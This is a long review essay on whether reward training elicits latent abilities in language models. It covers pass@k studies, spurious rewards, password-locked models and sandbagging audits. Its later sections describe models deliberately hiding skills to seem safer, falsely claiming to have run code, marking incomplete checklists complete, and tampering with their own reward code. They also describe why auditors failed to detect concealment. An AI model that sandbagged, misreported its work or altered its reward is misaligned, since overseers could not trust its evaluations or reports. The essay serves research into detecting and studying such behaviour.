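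On one problem, pass@1,024 rose from zero to 84%, but this reflected only six correct answers in 4,096 attempts, and blind guessing would produce about four. The evidence is stronger for a problem about counting divisors, which the base model never solved in 4,096 attempts and the trained model solved 74 times. However, only five of the 74 solutions were rigorous. If both models were equally likely to write a rigorous solution, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five came from the trained model, so even here the evidence that training made rigorous solutions more common is thin. Ordinary reward training without the drafts did about as well, with six acceptable solutions among 157 correct answers.

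The 96.7% figure is consistent with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who asked whether each problem had at least one sound solution. Deng counted every solution with a correct answer and chose problems on which models disagreed. On an ordinary test, most correct answers may well come from sound reasoning. But the disputed problems determine which model is ahead at large k, so anyone comparing models in that range has to check the reasoning or use tasks where guessing is very unlikely to succeed.

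### How far a reward can move a probability

Many training set-ups maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a constant β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of log(q/p₀). Here p₀ is the probability that the base model gives an answer and q the probability that the trained model gives it. Li and Liu use the known solution to this problem to analyse what training can do. The best possible distribution over answers y is

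q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the answer's reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To derive it, one sets the derivative of the objective with respect to each q(y) to zero. That gives R(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant, and solving for q(y) gives the formula.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(reward gap/β). If a correct answer earns 1, every other answer earns 0 and β is 0.1, the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

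| Probability of the correct answer before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% |

Training can thus turn a behaviour that someone would probably miss in a thousand attempts into the model's usual behaviour, only by reweighting what the model already did. The same training leaves a much rarer behaviour almost as hard to find as before. Seeing a behaviour after training is therefore weak evidence that it is new, and a behaviour that still doesn't appear may have been present but too rare at the start for training to make it common.

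The table shows the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. With β = 0.05, the formula would raise the behaviour that starts at one in 100 million to about 83%. But the algorithm can reinforce only what the model samples. Sun and colleagues' main experiment used 768 attempts per step, and at that rate the first success would take about 130,000 steps on average. Some recent runs, including Deng's, drop the penalty altogether, so the formula sets no limit and the main constraint is what the model samples.

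Ideal reweighting also can't explain why base models overtake trained ones. The formula raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem the model doesn't always solve, so pass@k should rise at every k. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed must come from ways that real training departs from the ideal. One likely cause is that the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so strengthening an approach that works on most of them can suppress one that a few others need. Another is that a training run strengthens the correct solutions it happens to sample, which makes equally good solutions it doesn't sample less likely.

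### Reachable within a budget

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that if k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large, even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. If a solution is 50 word fragments long and the vocabulary has 100,000 of them, random choice produces that exact solution about once in 10²⁵⁰ attempts. Almost any language model could solve almost any problem with unlimited attempts, so the fact that a base model could do so is not evidence about what training added.

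Li and Liu's accessible support avoids this problem because it covers only what a model can produce within finite budgets. They offer it as a way to diagnose claims and don't propose a single way to measure it. Whether training seems to create a behaviour or elicit it depends on the budget chosen. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in 128 attempts and about a 95% chance of appearing in 30,000. If training makes that behaviour common, someone who tested the base model 128 times would probably conclude that training created it, while someone who ran 30,000 attempts would probably conclude that training elicited it. Yue and colleagues' claim is substantial because they tie it to budgets of 128 to 1,024 attempts, which a developer can easily run.

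### Longer training and a search tool

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs they examined were too short and too narrow. In 2025, the ProRL team trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They suspected that earlier studies had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new patterns of reasoning after training, but also some loss of pass@k. Base models don't always catch up with trained ones as k increases. Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model improved on pass@k up to k = 1,024 and kept its lead on recent programming problems, where guessing doesn't work.

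Another reply concerns tasks in which the model can gather information as it goes. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of naming the nationality of a film's director. A model that doesn't know the answer must search for the film to identify the director, then search for the director. It can't do this in attempts limited to one search each, however many it makes. They therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching.

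The researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a search tool that returns one of ten paragraphs supplied with each question. They trained two versions on the same 200 questions, one using GRPO with a reward for exactly correct answers, and the other using supervised fine-tuning on one model solution per question, including the right searches. They then tested both on 100 problems of each of three kinds, with 64 attempts per problem and up to five searches per attempt. Mathematics problems without a search tool served as a control, since neither version had trained on mathematics.

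| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Base | Supervised | Reward-trained | Gained by reward training | Lost by reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the sequential questions, the curves crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues. The reward-trained model scored slightly lower than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but higher with 64 attempts (81% against 77%). Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training does expand what such a model can do, specifically on tasks where one search depends on another.

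The counts are too small to support this. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time, by an exact McNemar test. Scores also move easily. The supervised control solved five more mathematics problems than the base model, although its supervised training included no mathematics, and the reward-trained model solved 78 of the sequential questions 150 steps before the end of training and 81 at the end.

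The counts don't show that reward training helped specifically with sequential questions, because it also gained five problems and lost one when the two searches were independent. Across both kinds of question, it gained ten problems and lost two. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reward training helped with searching in general, though it is weaker because the two kinds of question were pooled after the results were known.

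The evidence for a difference from supervised fine-tuning is stronger. On the sequential questions, the reward-trained model solved nine problems that the supervised model missed, while the supervised model solved only one that the reward-trained model missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The supervised model had also become repetitive, averaging about 15 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the base model and 45 for the reward-trained one.

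Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, since both versions saw the same questions. But the training differed in other ways too. The model solutions followed a fixed template, and the supervised training took 12 minutes, while the reward training took 55 hours. Li and Liu argue that such comparisons should use supervised training on successful attempts selected using the same reward, because otherwise they mix the effect of the method with the effect of the examples. Zhai and colleagues' main comparison also used just one training run of each kind.

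Even the five gained problems may not have been beyond the base model. If it solved a problem in 1% of attempts, it would still fail 64 times in a row about 53% of the time. Zhai and colleagues define a model's boundary as everything it can solve with unlimited attempts. By that definition, the base model could already solve nearly everything, so no training could expand the boundary. Their more modest finding is that training reweighted strategies the base model already used. On the five problems, the base model usually found a useful first paragraph but failed to turn it into the right second search. Li and Liu would probably place solving these problems in the tail of what the model could already do.

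### Rewards that carry no information

A model's score may rise after training for reasons that have little to do with what the reward measured. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the seven-billion-parameter mathematics version of Qwen2.5 with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24 points, and rewarding correct ones by about 29. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

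A random reward favours no answer on average, so its effect on the score is surprising. Shao and colleagues trace this effect to a limit that GRPO places on how far one update can change a probability. The limit works unevenly and tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This Qwen model often wrote code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run it, and its answers were more often right when they included code. The habit became more common during training with random rewards. Since the rewards contained no information about mathematics, the model must already have had whatever ability produced these gains.

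Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that when they gave the same model the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word more than half of the time, presumably because it had seen many of the problems in its original training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model to recall answers, a much less interesting latent ability than reasoning.

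Contamination also complicates the comparison of base and trained models, because a base model that has seen a test may recall an answer in one of its many attempts. Deng used the 2025 and 2026 papers for the main comparison because they came out after the models' training data ended. On the 2024 paper, which the models may have seen, the base model led instead, by 72.3% to 68.3% at k = 1,024. Deng suspects contamination but has not confirmed it.

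Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used random rewards as a formal control. They had fine-tuned a newer Qwen model, with 36 billion parameters, to reason in Greek, and wanted to correct some unwanted behaviours by reward training. They trained three versions on different combinations of rewards. They trained a fourth with the same prompts and number of steps but gave it random numbers as rewards, much as Page and Neuringer's yoked pigeons received food regardless of what they pecked. Before training, they committed to withdrawing any result that the random-reward version matched.

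| | Before | Random rewards | Rewards for correctness, format and finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer on the requested line | 24.1% | 22.1% | 2.5% |
| Answer leaked into the reasoning | 3.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the Greek test | 73.7% | 74.0% | 77.2% |

The rewards clearly caused the improvements in format, but the researchers report the gain in accuracy as within the noise. Three of their earlier supervised training runs, which differed only in random seed, had scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Variation this large is also a reason to be cautious about the four-problem lead in Zhai and colleagues' search experiment.

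Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe any gain that also appears in the control as elicitation rather than learning, but a gain that doesn't appear in the control can be elicitation too. The control tests whether the content of the reward mattered, and a reward may be needed to make an existing behaviour more common. The Greek model already put its answer on the requested line 76% of the time, so raising this to 97.5% gave it no new capability.

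### Changing how the model searches

A better training algorithm gives limited help if ordinary sampling almost never finds a solution. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) cites a theoretical lower bound by Foster and colleagues on the number of samples that training needs under the penalty described above. The bound is on the order of the smaller of exp(R/β), where R is now the largest possible reward, and the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any answer. For the behaviour that rises from one in 10,000 to 69%, that factor is about 6,900. Yuan and Xie conclude that the base model must already give the solution a reasonable probability, or training has to search by brute force.

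Yuan and Xie propose changing a language model's input at each step of a puzzle. The model normally chooses its next move from the whole record of earlier moves. They instead had a separate model work out the current position after each move, and gave the playing model only that position. They first tested the idea with small neural networks on a simulated combination lock, which opens after ten correct choices in a row and resets after any mistake. A network given its current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while one given its past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

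They then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of puzzle, with the same reward algorithm in both conditions.

| Puzzles solved after training | Seeing the record of moves | Seeing the current position |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki (filling a grid that contains inequality signs) | 0.2% | 75.0% |

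On Sokoban and Futoshiki, reward training seemed nearly useless until the model could see the current position, and then it worked well. The earlier failure was therefore weak evidence about what the model could learn. In Li and Liu's terms, showing the position changes how the model generates its attempts, so it is more plausible that training created an ability here than in cases of simple reweighting. But the position itself also helps the model. To show that training created the ability, one would have to give the untrained model the position after every move too, and find that it still failed.

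Help from a stronger model raises the same issue. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reward training. The method raised pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a stronger model's solutions can extend the range of problems a weaker model can solve.

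Yue and colleagues have made a good case that common forms of reward training, on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly make a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, and often make it lose some rare successes. They haven't shown that reward training can do nothing more, and the exceptions suggest that the length of training, the choice of problems and the information available at each step all matter. Their critics have shown that correct answers at large k, when a model gets many attempts at each problem, are an unreliable measure of reasoning, especially in mathematics. The critics haven't yet shown a trained model that solves problems by sound reasoning where its base model fails even with the best available prompts and as many attempts as the training used. Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles come close, but also lack that comparison.

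## Language models with a deliberately hidden skill

In the experiments described so far, researchers could only infer from failed attempts what the learner could do before training. A model with a deliberately hidden skill removes this uncertainty. The experimenter has put the skill there and can check that it still works, so if a training method fails to bring it out, the method is at fault.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this approach with password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They wanted to know whether someone without the password could recover the skill by training the model. One reason this matters is that a model might sandbag, performing below its real ability on an evaluation and so appearing safer than it is.

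### Behind the password

For programming problems, Greenblatt and colleagues collected strong answers from a model with seven billion parameters and weak answers from one with about one billion. They then trained another copy of the larger model on both sets. It learned to give the strong answer when the prompt contained the password and the weak one when the password was missing or wrong. The locked model was certainly able to learn the strong answers, because it started from the same base as the model that wrote them.

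The researchers locked other models on competition mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, and critiques, in which the model explains what is wrong with a faulty program. They used separate problems for locking the models, recovering the skill and testing the result.

The model's scores with and without the password provide a scale for judging any attempt at recovery:

recovery = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

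If a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it, and training raises its score without the password to 50%, the training has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. Sun and colleagues could not calculate such a percentage for their factory puzzles, because nobody could measure the starting model's best possible performance.

### Recovery from rewards alone

In one set of experiments, the trainers had no good answers to show the model and could only mark its own answers right or wrong. They used two main methods.

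The researchers ran 50 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the locked model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems. The researchers kept the best 64 answers, choosing at random among ties, and trained the model to imitate them. The updated model then wrote the next round's answers.

Keeping one answer in ten makes correct answers at most ten times as common in the training data as in the model's output. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a round of 640 answers contains about six correct ones. The selection keeps all six, so nearly 10% of the training data is correct. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, about 94% of rounds contain no correct answer, and in those rounds it trains on 64 randomly chosen wrong answers.

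The other method was iterated preference training, which ran for 12 rounds. In each round, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems. When only one answer was right, training made it more probable relative to the wrong one. A model with success rate p produces such a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), so a model that succeeds 10% of the time produces about 198 of these pairs per round. At 1% it produces about 22, and at one in 10,000 it would produce two or three in the entire run.

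Both methods recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and critiques, as long as the model's visible behaviour was good enough to produce some successes. They did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated the one-billion-parameter model, which was very bad at competition problems. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models to output random text when the password was missing. These models almost never produced a correct answer, so the rewards had almost nothing to reinforce.

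The mathematics model could still solve problems when given the password. Its failure to improve is therefore direct evidence that reward training can fail to bring out a skill that a model fully has. The factory puzzles gave reason only to suspect this.

Partial credit made less difference here than it did for Sun and colleagues. Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded critiques for being close in meaning to a reference critique, and programs according to another language model's rating. These continuous rewards sped up learning somewhat but didn't change which skills came back. On programming, they eventually lowered performance because the highest-rated answers were not always correct programs. The benefit was probably modest because the locked models for programming and critiques already succeeded often enough to learn from a strict reward, whereas Sun and colleagues' starting model had no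 measurable successes.

Training a locked model first on a few answers from a model of intermediate strength helped more, and reward training then often reached high scores in fewer steps. These demonstrations raised the starting success rate, much as the warm-up did on the factory puzzles. But it was best to stop imitating them earlier than one would choose based on the model's score.

### What a demonstration adds

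Training on good demonstrations recovered the hidden skill far faster than training with rewards. On tasks with long written answers, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions were the exception and needed a few hundred examples.

One example can show a model which of two existing behaviours the trainer wants, though it can hardly teach the model to program. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised learner choosing among a set of possible rules. If only one rule fits the example, that example is enough to identify the rule, however complicated the rule is.

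A rough calculation shows why long answers are so effective. Suppose that, without the password, a locked model treats its strong behaviour as a million times less likely to be wanted than its weak one. A demonstrated program contains 200 word fragments, each on average 1.2 times as probable under the strong behaviour. The whole program is then 1.2²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10¹⁵, times as probable, which easily reverses the odds. If a correct multiple-choice answer has a probability of 60% under the strong behaviour and 25% under the weak one, it multiplies the odds by only 2.4, so it takes 16 such answers to reach even odds. Real training is less efficient, but long programs are still more effective than multiple-choice answers.

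The quality of the demonstrations limited how much of the hidden skill could be recovered. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often well short of its own performance with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap. People who want to elicit a skill that exceeds their own may therefore have to rely on rewards, which are less dependable.

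Recovery in one subject usually spread to others. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the rest, even when each branch had its own password. A model locked on both programming and mathematics could recover in both after demonstrations in one. The researchers suggest that giving true answers in general remains a more prominent option for the model than doing so only in, say, biology.

Some of the recovery may also have occurred because the locks were fragile. To check this, the researchers trained locked models on the weak model's answers, which should have taught them nothing useful. Their scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The increase was too small to explain the results of training on good demonstrations, but it suggests that almost any further training can loosen such a lock.

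Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a more deeply embedded lock would hold, using tiny models with 18 million parameters built for an artificial task. Each model had to apply a series of functions to four numbers. The weak behaviour skipped half of the 32 possible functions, leaving the numbers unchanged. Some models learned the task normally and acquired the lock afterwards, while others learned both behaviours together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent, but the number was still small.

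### When honest models improve too

A later experiment tested whether auditors could use training to identify models that were hiding skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. One team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. Two concealed skills on some tests, and three were honest. A model counted as concealing a skill if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on a test with its password than without it.

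The other team had to identify which models were concealing a skill, without knowing how the models had been made. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five correctly. In a later phase, the team could also train each model on up to 16 correct answers to the test questions, written by a stronger model. It then classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than expected from guessing.

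Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every concealing model. Demonstrations from tests on which a model was already doing its best did not. Such demonstrations give training little to correct, since the model already answers those questions well. Greenblatt and colleagues found that recovery does spread across subjects, but their demonstrations came from subjects in which the model was underperforming.

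Detection failed partly because the demonstration also raised some honest models' scores, so a higher score didn't prove that a model was concealing a skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one demonstration improves every concealing model and one in three honest models. If two models in five are concealing a skill, a model that improves has a 67% chance of being one of them. If only one in 100 is, the chance falls to about 3%.

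An honest model may score too low until an example shows it how long its answer should be or where to put it. A large gain from one example suggests that a model, whether honest or sandbagging, already had the ability, but it doesn't show why the model had failed to use it. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know the reason, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging.

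The study used ten models, including those from a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often such training would succeed or raise a false alarm elsewhere.

### Measuring how much training it takes

If one example can bring out a hidden skill, the amount of training needed to elicit a skill may show whether it was latent when nobody knows beforehand. One way to limit training is to change only a few of a model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a model before fine-tuning and the same model with all its parameters fine-tuned. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%.

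A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That leaves little room for a new skill, so most of what produced the improvement must already have been in the model. However, closing the easier half of a performance gap may largely be a matter of learning to answer in the expected form. The paper presents the method only as a potential way to distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching one.

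Donoway and colleagues propose measuring the information that a model takes from its training data. Their starting point is surprise, measured in bits. A correct answer to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits of surprise. For n training examples, they calculate the excess description length as

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

where ℓᵢ is the model's surprise at the i-th answer just before training on it, and L is its average surprise at new answers after all the training. The result is large if the model needed many surprising examples before it could predict well.

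Two models might each start with 20 bits of surprise per answer and end with 2 after 100 examples. One has a latent skill and drops to 2 bits after the first example. Its total surprise is 20 + 99 × 2 = 218 bits, so its EDL is 218 − 200 = 18 bits. The other learns steadily, so its surprise averages 11 bits and its EDL is 1,100 − 200 = 900 bits. The second model took 50 times as much information from the examples to reach the same performance.

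*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that this pattern holds in real models. Eliciting a skill required orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and a few bits from a single example were often enough to recover much of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether a model had relevant prior knowledge, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because the elicited tasks were easier.

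Counting bits also makes the results on locked models more consistent. Three hundred answers to four-option questions contain at most 600 bits. A single program of 200 word fragments also contains 600 bits if its average surprisal under the model is 3 bits per fragment. A skill that needs hundreds of short examples may therefore be no less latent than one that needs a single long example.

A low EDL is evidence of a latent skill only if the model has also improved a lot. For example, a model trained on random answers has an expected EDL of zero because it learns nothing that helps with new ones. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, since a different learning rate can change both the total surprise and the final performance. Donoway and colleagues add that a model may need to learn a format as well as a skill, so they advise scoring only the part of the output that contains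 the answer.

### Testing the inference on hidden habits

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used comparison models to test a similar inference about propensities rather than capabilities. All their models could write a flattering or distressed reply, for example, but some did so only in certain situations.

Researchers trained five small models to misbehave when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One ignored flaws in a user's reasoning, and another failed to mention obvious risks. Each of the five had a counterpart that behaved well throughout. Ten prompting techniques, each used to collect 100 answers per model, failed to distinguish the misbehaving models from their counterparts.

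Kane and colleagues then trained every model on blatant examples of the behaviour while updating only a random share of its parameters. When that share was 5%, the model with the hidden habit learned the behaviour faster than its counterpart in all five pairs. The difference disappeared when they trained too few parameters for either model to learn the behaviour, or so many that both did.

The researchers also tried to identify a model's hidden behaviour without comparing the model to a well-behaved counterpart, by training each of the five models on all five behaviours. Four models learned their own hidden behaviour most readily. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished, which none of the models learned well from limited training.

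The researchers also tested behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. It recovered this behaviour when 15–25% of the trainable parameters could change, while two comparison models fell well short of the level they reached with full training. In another comparison using the same examples, Gemma needed only 5%, so the exact threshold doesn't seem very informative.

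Kane and colleagues tested a Qwen model by comparing behaviours instead of models. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. For each behaviour, they divided the score after limited training by the score after full training. With 5% of the parameters, this ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours.

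That result fits a hidden tendency to make false claims, but it could also come from the model's earlier training. Developers usually train models not to abuse users or encourage drug use, so those behaviours may need more training to elicit than false claims about running code, which the model may have learned to avoid less strongly. The five matched pairs avoid this problem because both models in a pair learn the same behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or wrongly reports one, and it works only for behaviours that an auditor has already thought to test.

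### Simple switches and stubborn locks

The small amount of training needed to open a password lock may reflect the nature of the lock more than that of latent skills in general. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found that in many cases they could restore the hidden performance without any training, by changing a single internal quantity.

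A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. Tan and colleagues compared these states when a model was answering honestly and when it was underperforming. They took the direction v (scaled to length 1) in which the two differed on average, and the honest state's average position t along it. At one layer, they then replaced h with

h + (t − h·v)v

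which moves the state to the honest position along v and leaves everything else unchanged. Across three models, this worked in 28 of 33 runs with locks made by instructions, fine-tuning or reward training, and the median recovery was 96%. In these models the skill was intact, and something close to a switch determined whether the model used it.

The edit failed at every layer on circuit-breaking locks, which disrupt the model's internal states across many layers when the password is missing. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) had used such locks in *The Elicitation Game* to compare ways of eliciting hidden capabilities. Tan and colleagues opened these locks by replaying the internal traces that a password leaves in the model, and found that the exact content of the password mattered surprisingly little.

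Ordinary training can also fail on simpler locks. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had locked. Their own method adjusts attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. It finds the heads whose activity becomes least coordinated with related heads when a model underperforms, and trains small corrections to those heads alone.

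| Accuracy after each method (%) | Password lock, base model | Password lock, chat model | Circuit breaking, base model | Circuit breaking, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Training all parameters | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |
| Training a small add-on | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |
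| Training selected heads | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.7 | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 39.2 ± 5.8 |

The training figures are averages over five runs, shown with the variation between runs. On the password-locked models, training all parameters on a few demonstrations recovered little of the hidden skill, while putting five examples in the prompt worked well. On the circuit-broken base model, training worked better than prompting. An evaluator who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated some of the models.

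The tests used multiple-choice questions, for which Greenblatt and colleagues had also needed hundreds of examples, so these results do not necessarily contradict the finding that one demonstration is often enough. Needing a lot of training is therefore weak evidence that a skill is absent. A large improvement from very little training is better evidence that the skill was already present, if the model has learned more than the answer format.

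Skills that are latent for ordinary reasons may be harder to recover than any of these. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model was trained specifically in the hidden skill, which may keep that behaviour prominent. In their reward experiments, the weak model had also learned by imitating the strong one, so although its answers were poor, it attempted the right task and sometimes succeeded. A model with a naturally latent skill might never attempt the task in a useful way. It also might not have a switch, since it may have all the parts of a skill without ever combining them, as was perhaps true of the starting model for the factory puzzles.

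Taylor and colleagues think a model that concealed its abilities for reasons of its own might be easier to detect if it reasoned openly about its strategy, or harder if it adapted to attempts at elicitation. Password-locked models do neither, so unlocking them gives limited reassurance about such a model.

Skills that were hidden naturally and later uncovered would make a more realistic test than deliberately hidden ones. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes elicited capabilities from models long after release. Researchers could take one of those models, withhold the prompt that eventually worked, and measure how much training it takes to reach the same performance. Greenblatt and colleagues chose artificial locks partly because so few natural cases were known, so for now the test would cover only a handful of skills.

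## Training in small steps towards reward tampering

Researchers wanted to recover the password-locked models' hidden skill, but reward training can also strengthen behaviour that nobody wants. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, as the simulated bicycle did by circling. Reward tampering is an extreme form in which the model changes the code that calculates its reward. Ordinary chatbots almost never do this, so researchers who want to know whether training could make it common have the same problem Skinner had with the bowling pigeon, because the behaviour is too rare to reward.

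Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used Skinner's method of training in small steps. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), they trained language models on a sequence of tasks, each allowing more serious cheating than the last, and then gave the models a chance to alter their own reward. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues reran the sequence with small changes in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024).

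The first task of the rerun rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's philosophical views. The second rewarded it for overrating bad poems that the user planned to submit with a university application. The third and fourth rewarded it for recording that a checklist for an expensive experiment was complete when it wasn't. In the fifth, the user asked how many rounds of training had taken place, which the model could not find out, and the model had access to what looked like the code for its own reward. The researchers never trained on this task and only counted how often a model changed the code in its own favour.

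Denison and colleagues trained the model on its own highest-scoring attempts, using expert iteration as Greenblatt and colleagues did. In this version only cheating scored highly, so every training example showed cheating. In ordinary training, cheating would probably make up a small part of the rewarded behaviour. Denison and colleagues also ran a version somewhat closer to that, with similar results.

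"Sycophancy to Subterfuge" found that models trained on the earlier tasks in a sequence could go on to tamper with their reward. If a model does this more often after the sequence than before, the training has raised the rate, but it's still unclear what the training changed. The later tasks demand more technical skill than the earlier ones, and also more willingness to deceive the user. The sequence could therefore have made the model more willing to cheat, or it could have given an already willing model the practice it needed with files and commands. Researchers could test this by training a second model on the same file-handling tasks but rewarding only honest reports. If that model also began to tamper with its reward, practice would be the better explanation.

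### What the model could do before training

McKee-Reid and colleagues also tested models that had not been through the sequence. On the fourth task, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts, which puts its rate below about 0.03% by the rule of three. The researchers then let the model see its reward after each attempt, reflect on how to do better and try again in the same conversation. With the same weights, it cheated in 2% of 512 conversations (about ten).

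2% is about 67 times 0.03%, but a conversation allowed several attempts. Ten independent attempts at a rate of 0.03% would include a success about 0.3% of the time. Even compared with 0.3%, reflection made cheating at least six or seven times more likely. The effect was much larger in stronger models, one of which cheated in up to 97% of conversations.

The request to reflect contained no instructions for cheating, so by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition it was a reasonable prompt, and the strongest model already had the capability. GPT-4o-mini was far from reliable, but it could carry out the necessary steps. Each model also had a reason to cheat, because the reflection revealed that its honest answer had scored badly. These rates therefore don't show how often the models would cheat in ordinary use.

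Reflection alone never led gpt-4o-mini or the larger gpt-4o to tamper with the reward code in the fifth task. McKee-Reid and colleagues therefore trained gpt-4o-mini on the first four tasks, three times with ordinary expert iteration and three times with examples it had produced through reflection. They then tested it without reflection. The model tampered, very rarely, in two of the three runs with reflection and in none of the ordinary runs. However, only one ordinary run completed the training sequence, because in the other two the model produced fewer than ten successful examples to train on at the third task. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that reflection mattered.

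### Can, tends to, and could learn to

When people worry about reward tampering, they may mean that a model can do it, that it tends to do it, or that training could give it that tendency. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A few clear successes are good evidence that a model can cheat in a given way, as long as the prompt didn't supply the method. Finding out whether it tends to cheat requires measuring how often it does so under stated conditions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's low rate could come from inability or from reluctance, and it might rise a great deal under other conditions, as gpt-4o-mini's did when it could reflect.

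Testing the third claim requires comparing models with different training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which was trained with rewards to reason, hacked at a substantially higher rate than V3. But the two models' training differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

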